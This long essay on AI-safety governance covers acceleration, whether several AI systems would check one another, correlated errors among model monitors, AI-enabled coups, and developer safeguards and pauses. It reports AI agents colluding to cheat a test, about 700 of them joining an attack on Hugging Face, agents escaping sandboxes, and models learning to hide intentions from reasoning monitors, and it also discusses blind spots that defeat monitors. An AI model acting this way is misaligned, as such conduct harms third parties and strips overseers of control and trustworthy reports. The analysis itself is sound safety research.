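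Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that percentage using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if an extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate the actual figure at around 9 per cent since the arrival of coding agents, based on the gains that AI engineers report. Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software on their own. The feedback is therefore about three fifths as strong as it would need to be, though it seems to be getting stronger.

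The 15 per cent threshold is very uncertain, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow threefold a year. If algorithms instead improve tenfold a year, which was Ho's later best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which AI would already have passed. If research effort also grows tenfold a year, the threshold returns to 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so its research effort may well be growing much faster than threefold a year.

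The 9 per cent figure is no more certain, because people may misjudge how much AI helps them. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while the figure in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview was about four times. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Both of Anthropic's findings could be right, because if AI made half of the work four times as fast and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would go only 1.6 times as fast.

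Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not bring the leader much closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it could be limited to narrow abilities. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving much at other valuable work. The acceleration might also stop after a short spurt. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

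Growing revenue can pay for more chips and data, which could keep capabilities accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than one driven by algorithms, which would give followers more time to respond.

In METR's note, two of the paper's authors say they don't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A paper by 22 researchers in September 2026 also took this possibility seriously. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimates a chance of over 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement.

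An AI that could do this would not necessarily set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues stress that fully automated research could still slow down if new ideas became hard enough to find. Several developers might also reach that point within weeks of one another. Each would then have its own feedback loop, and the first would extend its lead only if its doubling time was already very short.

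## When many AI systems would restrain one another

If several developers reach advanced AI within weeks of one another, people will soon be living with many such systems. The fifth premise of the argument from cost, that no comparable AI can restrain the first while it is alone, is true almost by definition. It gives a reason to think people would be safer with many systems than with one, but only if the others would restrain the first. A second system might instead help the first, ignore it, or fail to notice what it was doing.

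### What an AI ecology would need

Whether an AI ecology would protect people depends on six conditions.

1. There are several systems, rather than one system running many times.
2. They have comparable power.
3. Their faults are independent, so a flaw in one doesn't make the same flaw more likely in another.
4. They have different owners or aims, so they don't all gain from the same harmful act.
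5. They can detect a harmful member and stop it in time.
6. They have a reason to do so that serves people, and not only themselves.

The table applies these conditions to three populations.

| Condition | A million copies of one model | Five models from five firms | One strong system among many weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable power | Yes | Roughly, if leads are short | No |
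| Independent faults | No | Partly | Partly |
| Different owners or aims | Only if others can run the model | Different owners, perhaps similar aims | Usually |
| Able to detect and stop harm | Only harm the model can recognise | Only if they can see one another's work | Doubtful |
| A reason to protect people | All or none | Some may have one | Some may have one |

The copies do worst on independence. If training has taught a model that a certain kind of fraud is acceptable, the copy that audits the accounts will have the same flaw as the copy that commits the fraud. Having different owners helps only a little. If a thousand organisations run the same open-weight model, each can tell its copies to protect its interests, and the copies may well compete, but they will all share any flaw in the weights.

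Five models from five firms come closest to an ecology. Their main weakness is detecting and stopping harm. A company rarely lets a competitor's AI inspect its computers, so four of the systems might see only what the fifth does in public. An AI that noticed something wrong would have no authority to shut the other system down, so it would have to tell its owner, who would have to persuade a court or government to act.

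A large coalition of weak systems might match a strong one in some kinds of work. But a much more capable system can act in ways that none of them understands, and adding more weak systems doesn't fix that.

### The case for many systems

The writer Ramez Naam compares two visions of a safe future. In one, the most trustworthy people build a single, extremely powerful AI and get it right. In the other, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and many people can respond when something goes wrong. Naam prefers the second because, historically, societies with many centres of power have done the most for their people's welfare and freedom, while some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from giving too much power to one person, group or government. He expects accidents and misuse, as with the printing press and the internet, but thinks anyone who wants to concentrate such a powerful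 technology needs better evidence than thought experiments.

One reader replied that diversity isn't good in itself, since nobody would feel safer in a world with many kinds of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This is a fair objection to the historical argument, because an advanced AI might do much more damage before others respond than a person with a printing press could.

Beren Millidge gives two further reasons to prefer many systems. The first is that developers get more than one attempt. If the first advanced AI has a serious flaw but can't take over, developers can study the flaw and avoid it in the next system. Millidge points out that the alignment researchers of 2015 would almost certainly have failed to make GPT-4 safe without seeing it or any of its predecessors. Methods that work fairly well came from years of trial and error with earlier models.

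Millidge's other reason is that societies include many criminals and people without a conscience, but mostly function because everyone else keeps these people in check. A population of AI systems might keep a few badly made members in check in the same way. He adds that this works only if attack isn't much easier than defence.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that nobody needs to build a single all-purpose agent. Developers could deliberately divide the work among many AI services instead, each with a limited task such as designing a component or checking a proof. One service could propose a plan, and others, built differently and with no stake in the plan, could look for faults in it. Drexler thought people could make collusion difficult by varying what the systems know and limiting what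 they learn about one another. Owners would have to maintain these differences even though removing them could often save money. Today's coding agents are also less limited than the services he had in mind.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues for using diverse groups of AI agents in scientific discovery. One of its examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, and an influential study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few researchers kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be correct. A more uniform community might have abandoned it. Similarly, one unusual AI might notice a danger that all the others had missed. But the researchers who were right about ulcers took decades to convince everyone else, and anyone warning about a dangerous AI might have only days to do so.

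Whether many systems are safer than one depends largely on whether a single badly made system is enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each system has a 20 per cent chance of being badly made.

| Population | Chance of catastrophe if one badly made system is enough | Chance if it takes a majority |
|---|---|---|
| One system | 20% | 20% |
| Five systems with independent faults | 67% | 6% |
| Five systems with identical faults | 20% | 20% |

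Five independent systems are much safer than one if the well-made majority can contain the rest, but much more dangerous otherwise. Naam and Millidge hope the majority can, while the reader who brought up weapons fears it can't. Having five makes no difference if they all have the same faults.

### Whether the systems would all go wrong together

Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be alike in this way. His argument starts from the facts that weaken the third premise, namely that training is expensive and copying is cheap.

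The owner of the first advanced AI will run many copies and adapt them to different jobs, because training a new model for each job would cost far more. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that AI than to train a competitor. A few, such as governments, will want their own, and they will copy the method that worked, because a new one would risk an expensive failure. Developers will use the first system to help build its successors, which will tend to inherit its alignment, good or bad. Smaller and more reckless groups will eventually be able to build an AI as good as the first, but Hubinger expected the leading systems to be far ahead by then.

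He concluded that well-made and badly made advanced AIs are unlikely to exist at the same time. If so, people can't count on the good ones to defeat the bad ones. Very similar systems would also find it easy to cooperate, which makes wars between AIs less likely but could deprive people of a warning. A deceptive AI that expects to be replaced by a system with different aims might act too early and get caught. If its replacement will probably have the same aims, it can wait, and all such systems can act together once nobody can stop them.

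Rohin Shah agreed that the algorithms would be similar but doubted that this would make the systems equally well aligned. Developers adapt a general model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Shah expected these examples to differ a lot between jobs and to have a large effect on alignment. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mainly directs it to a task it can already do and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Shah doubted that models would have such aims. Even if they did, he saw no reason why badly aligned models would all have the same wrong one.

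Shah also questioned whether similar systems would cooperate so easily. People are built very alike and still fail to cooperate. Even two identical AIs could conflict if each wanted its own owner to be the richer one.

Shah listed five ways people might be warned that an AI was deceptive. The AI might be too incompetent for its deception to matter much, it might try a plan and fail, or it might gamble on a bad plan because it was about to be replaced. A researcher might expose it, or another AI might. Shah thought similarity between systems would clearly reduce the chance of only the last. The fifth premise is about that last way, so his reply is more reassuring about the first advanced AI in general than about whether other AIs would restrain it. He did expect most systems to be about equally well aligned, though for the more hopeful reason that people would work to make all of them safe.

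Since 2020, several companies have trained their own leading models instead of licensing someone else's, so there are more separate models than Hubinger's argument suggests. But most of these companies train similar networks on much of the same text, and some use distillation to train on the outputs of one another's models. Models trained separately may therefore still share faults.

### Why shared faults matter so much

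Suppose five AI monitors check the work of another system, and each misses a dangerous fault 10 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous faults are of a kind that none of the monitors can recognise, perhaps because nothing like them appeared in the text they all learned from. For the remaining faults, their misses are still independent. The chance that all five miss a fault becomes

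0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05

or one in 20, which is 5,000 times higher. Another 95 monitors with the same blind spot would hardly reduce it. Replacing just one of the five with a monitor that doesn't share the blind spot, and misses 10 per cent of faults of every kind, would reduce it to about one in 200.

Statisticians use a similar idea to estimate how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

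effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated (c = 0), and as one vote if they always err together (c = 1). At a correlation of 0.39, they count as about 2.2 votes, and adding more judges can never bring the total above 2.6.

Kohli (2026) measured that correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. It is somewhat higher than the 0.31 implied by the five-monitor example, so a shared blind spot of 5 per cent is not an extreme assumption, at least if monitoring resembles the tasks in Kohli's study.

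### How often today's models make the same mistakes

Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote of the models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11.

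Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings. Difficult questions also make the models more likely to fail together. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall in the main test, or about 14 per cent with a finer measure. The panel was also worth only two votes on a separate task in which models chose the better of two answers. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered little of the lost accuracy.

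A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined which wrong answers models choose, using 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen at random. On the second, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same basic design, but models with no known connection also often agreed.

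Random choice is a low standard for judging how often models fail together, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of tests. For each pair of models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, then calculates how much more often the pair fails together than those estimates predict. The correction doesn't adjust for question difficulty, so part of the excess may come from hard questions that both models fail. For an AI ecology, the correction may also remove too much, because a mistake that tempts every model is a blind spot that a population of monitors would share.

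Tieman and Markou also tested whether more varied models share fewer errors. They collected each model's answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, which works better when the answers have more patterns in common. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect. Choosing models whose answers have fewer patterns in common therefore seems to roughly halve excess shared error, but Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a panel chosen this way performs better.

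Using models with different names or origins is a less reliable way to get that variety. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten open-weight judges was equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones. The average error correlation between different models was 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training.

A majority vote can also waste what independence a panel has. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best model's 90.5 per cent.

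A safety system could make better use of that one model by acting on any single alarm instead of waiting for a majority, but this would produce more false alarms. If each of 15 monitors independently and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless actions, more than half of those actions would set off at least one alarm. People would then need another way to find out which alarms were real. That might be practical for rare and drastic actions, such as starting to train a new model, but not for every line of code.

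Improving the models may not make their faults more independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. But better models also make fewer mistakes, so they can still share fewer of them. Suppose two models are both wrong on 20 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those. They share a mistake on 10 per cent of all questions. If two better models are both wrong on only 2 per cent and give the same wrong answer on 90 per cent of those, they share a mistake on 1.8 per cent.

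That is a great improvement for ordinary work, but it might not be for restraining a hostile AI, which wouldn't choose its actions at random. Such an AI could look for whatever the others consistently fail to recognise. A smaller blind spot is harder to find, but the AI could use it just as well once it found it.

Kim and colleagues also found that when a model judged others by comparing their answers with its own, it overrated less accurate models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it couldn't recognise a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A weak monitor that judged a strong system this way would raise false alarms about good work and approve any mistakes the two shared.

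None of these tests measures what the models would do with power. Two models can make the same legal error and have very different aims, or the reverse. The studies give good reason to doubt that monitors from different companies would fail independently, but they provide much less evidence on Shah's question of whether badly aligned systems would all have the same aims.

### The attack on Hugging Face

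An incident in July 2026 gives more direct evidence about how AI agents treat one another. OpenAI was testing its agents on cybersecurity problems when many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in the agents' records. About 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. This cheating led to the attack, which about 700 of them joined.

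Most of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Nobody had told the copies to work together, but they did so despite being kept in separate environments. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the group. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), one agent tried to delay before it was apparently persuaded to do this. The attack went ahead even though the other 500 or so agents did not join it.

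This is strong evidence that having many copies is not in itself a safeguard, but weaker evidence about copies given different jobs. All the agents were taking the same kind of test, so they had a common interest in cheating, and the published summary doesn't describe any whose job was to watch the others. A copy told to guard the system, and trained to do it well, might have behaved differently.

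The incident can't show how models from different developers would have behaved. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the model that did most of the work, but the same company had trained both. A competitor's model might have refused to help or reported the others. It might also have joined, since models from different companies share many mistakes and may share other tendencies.

The investigation showed one practical advantage of having several developers. The records were too long for people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the models involved. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have detected a lie. A capable model from another company could also have had faults, but it would not have been investigating an attack that its own copies took part in.

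### How people could lose out among balanced AIs

AI systems could restrain one another and still leave people worse off. For several centuries, a balance of power protected the states of Europe from being ruled by any one of them, but it did not protect much of the rest of the world, which many of those same states conquered.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies risks from AI, argued in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI that people can lose control of their future to many AI systems collectively, without any one system controlling the others. The systems don't need a common plan. If each takes a little more land, money or influence for its own purposes, people can end up with almost none.

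Competition could have this effect even if most of the systems started out well aligned. Millidge worries that an AI that spends some of its resources on people will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on growth. Suppose two AI-run businesses start out the same size. The first reinvests everything and doubles every year. The second gives a tenth of its gains to people and grows by 90 per cent a year. After 50 years the first is 13 times as large as the second, and the second's share of their combined wealth has fallen to about 7 per cent.

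People might not mind a small share of an enormous economy. In the example, the generous business gives them more every year, so a falling share doesn't harm them by itself. It becomes dangerous if the larger business can outbid them for things in limited supply, such as land and energy, or use its wealth to change the laws that protect them. Governments could prevent some of this by taxing both businesses equally for people's benefit, since neither would then gain an advantage by being less generous. But governments would need to stay strong enough to collect the tax.

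Millidge also describes a slower danger: AI systems that keep learning from one another could gradually change their aims, as human cultures do. Many more possible aims neglect people than serve them, so even random changes would tend to make the systems less aligned. People could correct this drift by regularly retraining or replacing the systems, if they noticed it in time and were still able to.

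A post on the forum LessWrong describes how competition could also weaken people's ability to notice danger. Developers who are racing will let AI systems do research, manage investments, run companies and decide which other AIs to trust. Human approval slows this down, so the developers will require less and less of it. The AIs may find it more efficient to build many specialised systems than one general one. The post predicts that a rapidly changing ecosystem of artificial life-forms will take over more and more of the Earth's resources, with no central point of control. Inspecting each system separately might not reveal the danger, because the danger would come from how the systems interact, just as a financial crash can result from trades that each looked sensible.

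*The Next Ecology*, another forum post from 2026, imagines a population of AI systems that begins outside any developer's control. An open-weight model earns or steals enough money to rent its own computers, copies itself, and experiments with changes to the copies. Versions that are better at getting resources spread faster. The author guesses that such self-copying models will appear by the end of 2027, but also estimates that running a frontier model takes about a million dollars' worth of hardware, a serious obstacle for a program without an owner. If costs fell enough, the result could satisfy most of the conditions for an ecology. Many systems with different aims and perhaps comparable power would have good reasons to fight one another over computers, but no obvious reason to protect people.

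One reader of the LessWrong post suggested a world order that protects the interests of every kind of participant, so that all of them have a reason to maintain it. This makes some sense, because an AI that worries about stronger rivals has a reason to support rules against theft, and rules that protect everyone protect people too. But the AIs could agree on rules that protect only one another. People would be safest while the AIs still needed something from them, such as labour, legal permission or control of the power supply, and while leaving people out would make the agreement harder to keep.

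## Checks on the leading system and its owner

While one AI system is dominant, no other AI can restrain it, so people have to. The system might act against its owner's intentions, for example by copying itself to computers the owner doesn't control. The owner might also seize power using a system that works exactly as intended.

### Why an obedient system can still be dangerous

A perfectly obedient system could make it much easier for its owner to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers willing to carry out their orders. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would need hardly anyone. Strikes would also be much less effective, since AI could do the strikers' jobs.

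Forethought describes several routes to a coup. A head of state might insist that military robots obey even his illegal orders. A chief executive who has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AIs could have those AIs give the next model a secret loyalty to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including some that eventually control an army's robots. Or a few people could keep the best system to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. Plotters might not need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

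These routes are all more dangerous when one project is far ahead. If several projects have comparable systems, each can use its AIs to check the others' AIs for secret loyalties. A sole project would know far more than anyone else about how to hide a loyalty, and any AIs it used to search for one might have the same loyalty. It would also have less reason to share its best system, since no competitor could take its customers. The government and the army would both depend on it as their only supplier.

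In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said he expects one to five companies to own the leading systems, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. The values of about ten minds could then decide almost everything, however many copies were running. Nobody can yet choose those values reliably. If researchers learn how, Kokotajlo expects the companies' chief executives to make the choice by default, which he finds terrifying. He would prefer a democratic process in which everyone has a vote on the values.

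Developers could instead train the system to refuse orders that would help someone seize power. But such a system is no longer fully under its owner's control, as Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* observes. If it misjudges which orders are legitimate, it might refuse to let its owner correct it. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law, which gives them a standard that neither they nor their owners choose. The law may not forbid building a secret loyalty into a model, though, so Forethought wants a separate rule against that. A system also needs some way to decide what to do when a president and a court disagree about what the law says.

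The two dangers can also occur together. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about Forethought's report, argued that anyone who attempts such a coup will make it easy for a badly aligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters have to trust the AI with the means to seize power, and they can't easily use people to supervise it. Forethought similarly thinks a coup with a deceptive AI might succeed for a while, until the AI removed the people who launched it.

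Obedience can still be desirable despite these risks. Suppose perfect obedience removed a 10 per cent chance that the system would turn on everyone, but raised the chance of a coup from 2 to 6 per cent. People would be safer overall. If the chance of a coup rose to 15 per cent instead, they would be worse off. Nobody knows the real figures, but most of the increase in coup risk depends on how easily one person can take control of the system, and people can make that harder.

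### Limits on tasks, internal use and copies

Most of the available measures work better against a disobedient system than against its owner, because the owner usually operates them.

| Measure | Against a system that defies its owner | Against an owner who seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| Limited tasks and permissions | Reduce what the system can reach | Little use, since the owner sets the limits |
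| Tests before internal use | May reveal bad aims before the system has real work | Useful if outsiders look for secret loyalties |
| A cap on copies | Leaves less activity to watch | Useful if someone else can enforce it |
| Monitoring | May catch harmful acts in time | Useful if the owner can't switch it off |
| Security for the weights | Makes escape harder | Useful if it also restricts executives |
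| Divided authority | Reduces careless decisions | Forces a plotter to involve more people |
| Outside evaluators | May find faults that staff missed | Give other people a chance to notice |
| Readiness to stop | Limits further harm | Little use if the owner makes the decision |

A developer can limit each copy's permissions to the tools and data its job requires. A copy that checks mathematical proofs, for example, doesn't need internet access. These limits can fail if the software that enforces them has flaws. In autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents used previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes to leave their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found.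 It said it had found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, but a more capable system might find one.

Commercial pressure also works against narrow permissions. An AI that can use more tools can do more work, so a developer that has spent all its money building the system will want to loosen the limits.

Testing a model before release is too late if the developer is already using it internally. The owner of the first advanced AI would probably use it for research long before selling it, and could give it access to the company's code, chips and plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) records that in mid-2025 one company had finished its outside safety tests only after broad internal deployment. Another had completed outside tests for cyberattack ability, scheming (the pursuit of hidden aims) and situational awareness (a model's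 knowledge of its own circumstances) before most staff could use the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders can use it. Such a review can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until the test is over. Someone who has given a model a secret loyalty would also train it to pass. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model's behaviour, because evidence of tampering might be easier to find there.

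A cap on the number of copies makes the system easier to supervise. Suppose 100,000 copies each take 1,000 actions a day, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000. That produces 10,000 false alarms a day. If one person can check 50 a day, the developer needs 200 people for the false alarms alone. With 1,000 copies, it would need two.

A cap also limits how many copies can work together, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face. But a capped system may still do a great deal if each copy runs faster or thinks longer, so a cap on total computing power would be harder to get around. Either cap would be expensive, because a builder with enough chips for half a million copies would have to leave nearly all of them idle or use them for something less profitable. An owner who wanted power could lift a cap that the company had set for itself. A cloud company or a government could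 enforce one from outside if it controlled enough chips.

### Monitoring and security

OpenAI uses automatic monitors to watch its models and pass anything suspicious to other AI systems to investigate. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely breaches of the most important security limits, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the inference it covers. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would therefore have to run about a sixth fewer copies.

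Half an hour is quick for a human organisation, but Amodei expects copies of an advanced AI to work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If raising the alert and checking it each took 30 minutes, each copy could do 10 to 100 hours of human work in the meantime. Monitoring would be much safer if the system had to wait for approval before any drastic action, though this would slow its work.

Monitors are also less reliable when a model hides what it is doing. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of harmful plans. OpenAI's research in 2025 found that a model that knows it is monitored can learn to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, according to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI now tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment.

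Monitors and records offer no protection against an owner, such as a chief executive, who can switch off the monitors or delete the records. Forethought suggests that developers keep logs of internal use and share them with trusted outsiders, and that AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A false alert could seriously harm an innocent person, so someone would have to check each alert before anyone acted on it.

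Securing the model weights protects against theft and makes it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere. A thief might remove the safeguards from a stolen model. Kokotajlo says security staff at the leading companies assume Chinese intelligence has probably already got into their systems and could take what it really wanted. He says the companies avoid some stronger measures because these would slow them down.

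Forethought worries most about insiders, especially executives who can demand access that nobody else has. It recommends storing a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code computed from the file, in several safe places as soon as training ends. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the code again later, and a different result means that somebody has changed the file since training ended. This check would not detect a secret loyalty that the owner had put in during training.

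Very strict security can make the owner more powerful. If only three executives may use the best model, thieves will have fewer ways in, but those executives will have the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Forethought would share dangerous abilities with several trusted bodies, such as auditors, the legislature and the executive branch. Where possible, it would give the public abilities that are mostly useful for ordinary planning. Wider access gives thieves more targets, so the best arrangement depends on whether theft or a coup is more likely.

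### Dividing power over the system

A company can divide authority so that no one can train, change or use its most powerful model without other people's agreement. Different teams might control different stages of development, and several people might have to review each change to the training code. These checks protect against careless decisions as well as deliberate misuse.

Dividing authority works only if the people who share it are free to say no. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The senior staff can warn the leadership but can't overrule it.

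A company can also decide on its own to reorganise the people who provide the checks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) says that OpenAI denied this and said the research leaders for each area of risk now reported to its head of safety.

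Automation could weaken divided authority further. If AI systems do the work of all the separate teams and obey the same executive, the division no longer limits that executive's power. Forethought recommends that different human teams keep control of different stages even when AI could do everything. This would slow development, so a company in a close race might be reluctant to do it.

Outside evaluators have more freedom to criticise, but the company decides what they see unless the law requires otherwise. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI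 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The leading system will become harder to evaluate as its lead grows. If no other organisation has a comparable AI, evaluators may have to rely on the system to examine itself, or on weaker tools that miss what it does.

### Why stopping depends on the lead

A developer that can't make its system safe in time can stop training it, stop using it, or both. How much this weakens its position depends largely on how far ahead it is. If its followers carry on at the same pace, a pause shortens its lead by the length of the pause. A developer seven months ahead would lose about 5 per cent of its lead in an 11-day pause. The same pause would have cut Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the simulated network attack from 16 days to five.

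The leader could lose less from a pause than estimated if followers depend on its outputs for distillation, since the pause would hold them back too. It could lose much more if its AI is speeding up its own research, because each lost day would have brought more progress than the one before.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised a pause in development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer promises one when Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this change is that if careful developers stop while less careful ones are close behind, the less careful ones will soon have the best systems, and the pause may have made nobody safer.

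But the developer judges its own lead, and it has an interest in judging it too small for the promise to apply. Leads have been short, with a new model typically taking first place on Epoch AI's index after about seven weeks. A promise that applies only to a developer with a significant lead might therefore never apply to anyone in a close race. It would apply in the situation the argument from cost describes, where nobody else can build a comparable system for some time. The owner of a dominant system can stop for longer than any developer can today without being overtaken, if it knows it is dominant and wants to use the time for safety.

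### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their work between July and September 2026, although neither had a clear lead. OpenAI's pauses mostly concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

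| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research computing for tasks that could run code or reach the internet, after the July attack | Varied by task | OpenAI restored a more restricted service and reviewed tasks one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Training resumed under tighter controls |
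| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | OpenAI first ran smaller-scale training and tests to check the model's behaviour and its own safeguards |
| Many Astra training and evaluation tasks | Until each moved to a more secure environment | Some tasks already met the new standards in August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models, after a model gained limited internet access in September | 11 days | Both resumed on 1 October |
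| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced by 18 November | OpenAI went on to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra |

Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Withholding a release keeps a model from the public, but it doesn't prevent the company from using the model internally or training its successor.

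Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' cyber abilities and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Halting the evaluations was a sensible response to tests in which its models had broken into real organisations, but outsiders learned less about the models while the halt lasted.

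These pauses are good evidence that a leading company will sometimes give up progress for safety without being legally required to. They went further than a delayed release, because OpenAI stopped training and, in September, also stopped internal use. The September pause came while competitors were close behind, a situation in which Anthropic's new policy no longer commits it to pausing.

The training pauses are weaker evidence about what the owner of a dominant system would do. The completed ones were short, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to start again. OpenAI paused in July and September only after its models had already got past their limits. With a much more capable system, the first such incident might do damage that no pause could undo. The company would also have more to gain from continuing if the system were doing most of its research.

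The ability to stop the leading system protects people from its owner only if someone other than the owner can order the stop, because a chief executive who plans to seize power won't pause the system that makes it possible.

### Voluntary promises and legal powers

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same. Evaluators inside a company can examine a model while it is still in training, including one that the public never sees. They may also hear of problems before the company has prepared an account of them. But the company that invited them can limit what they see or ask them to leave, and without legal powers they can't stop a training run.

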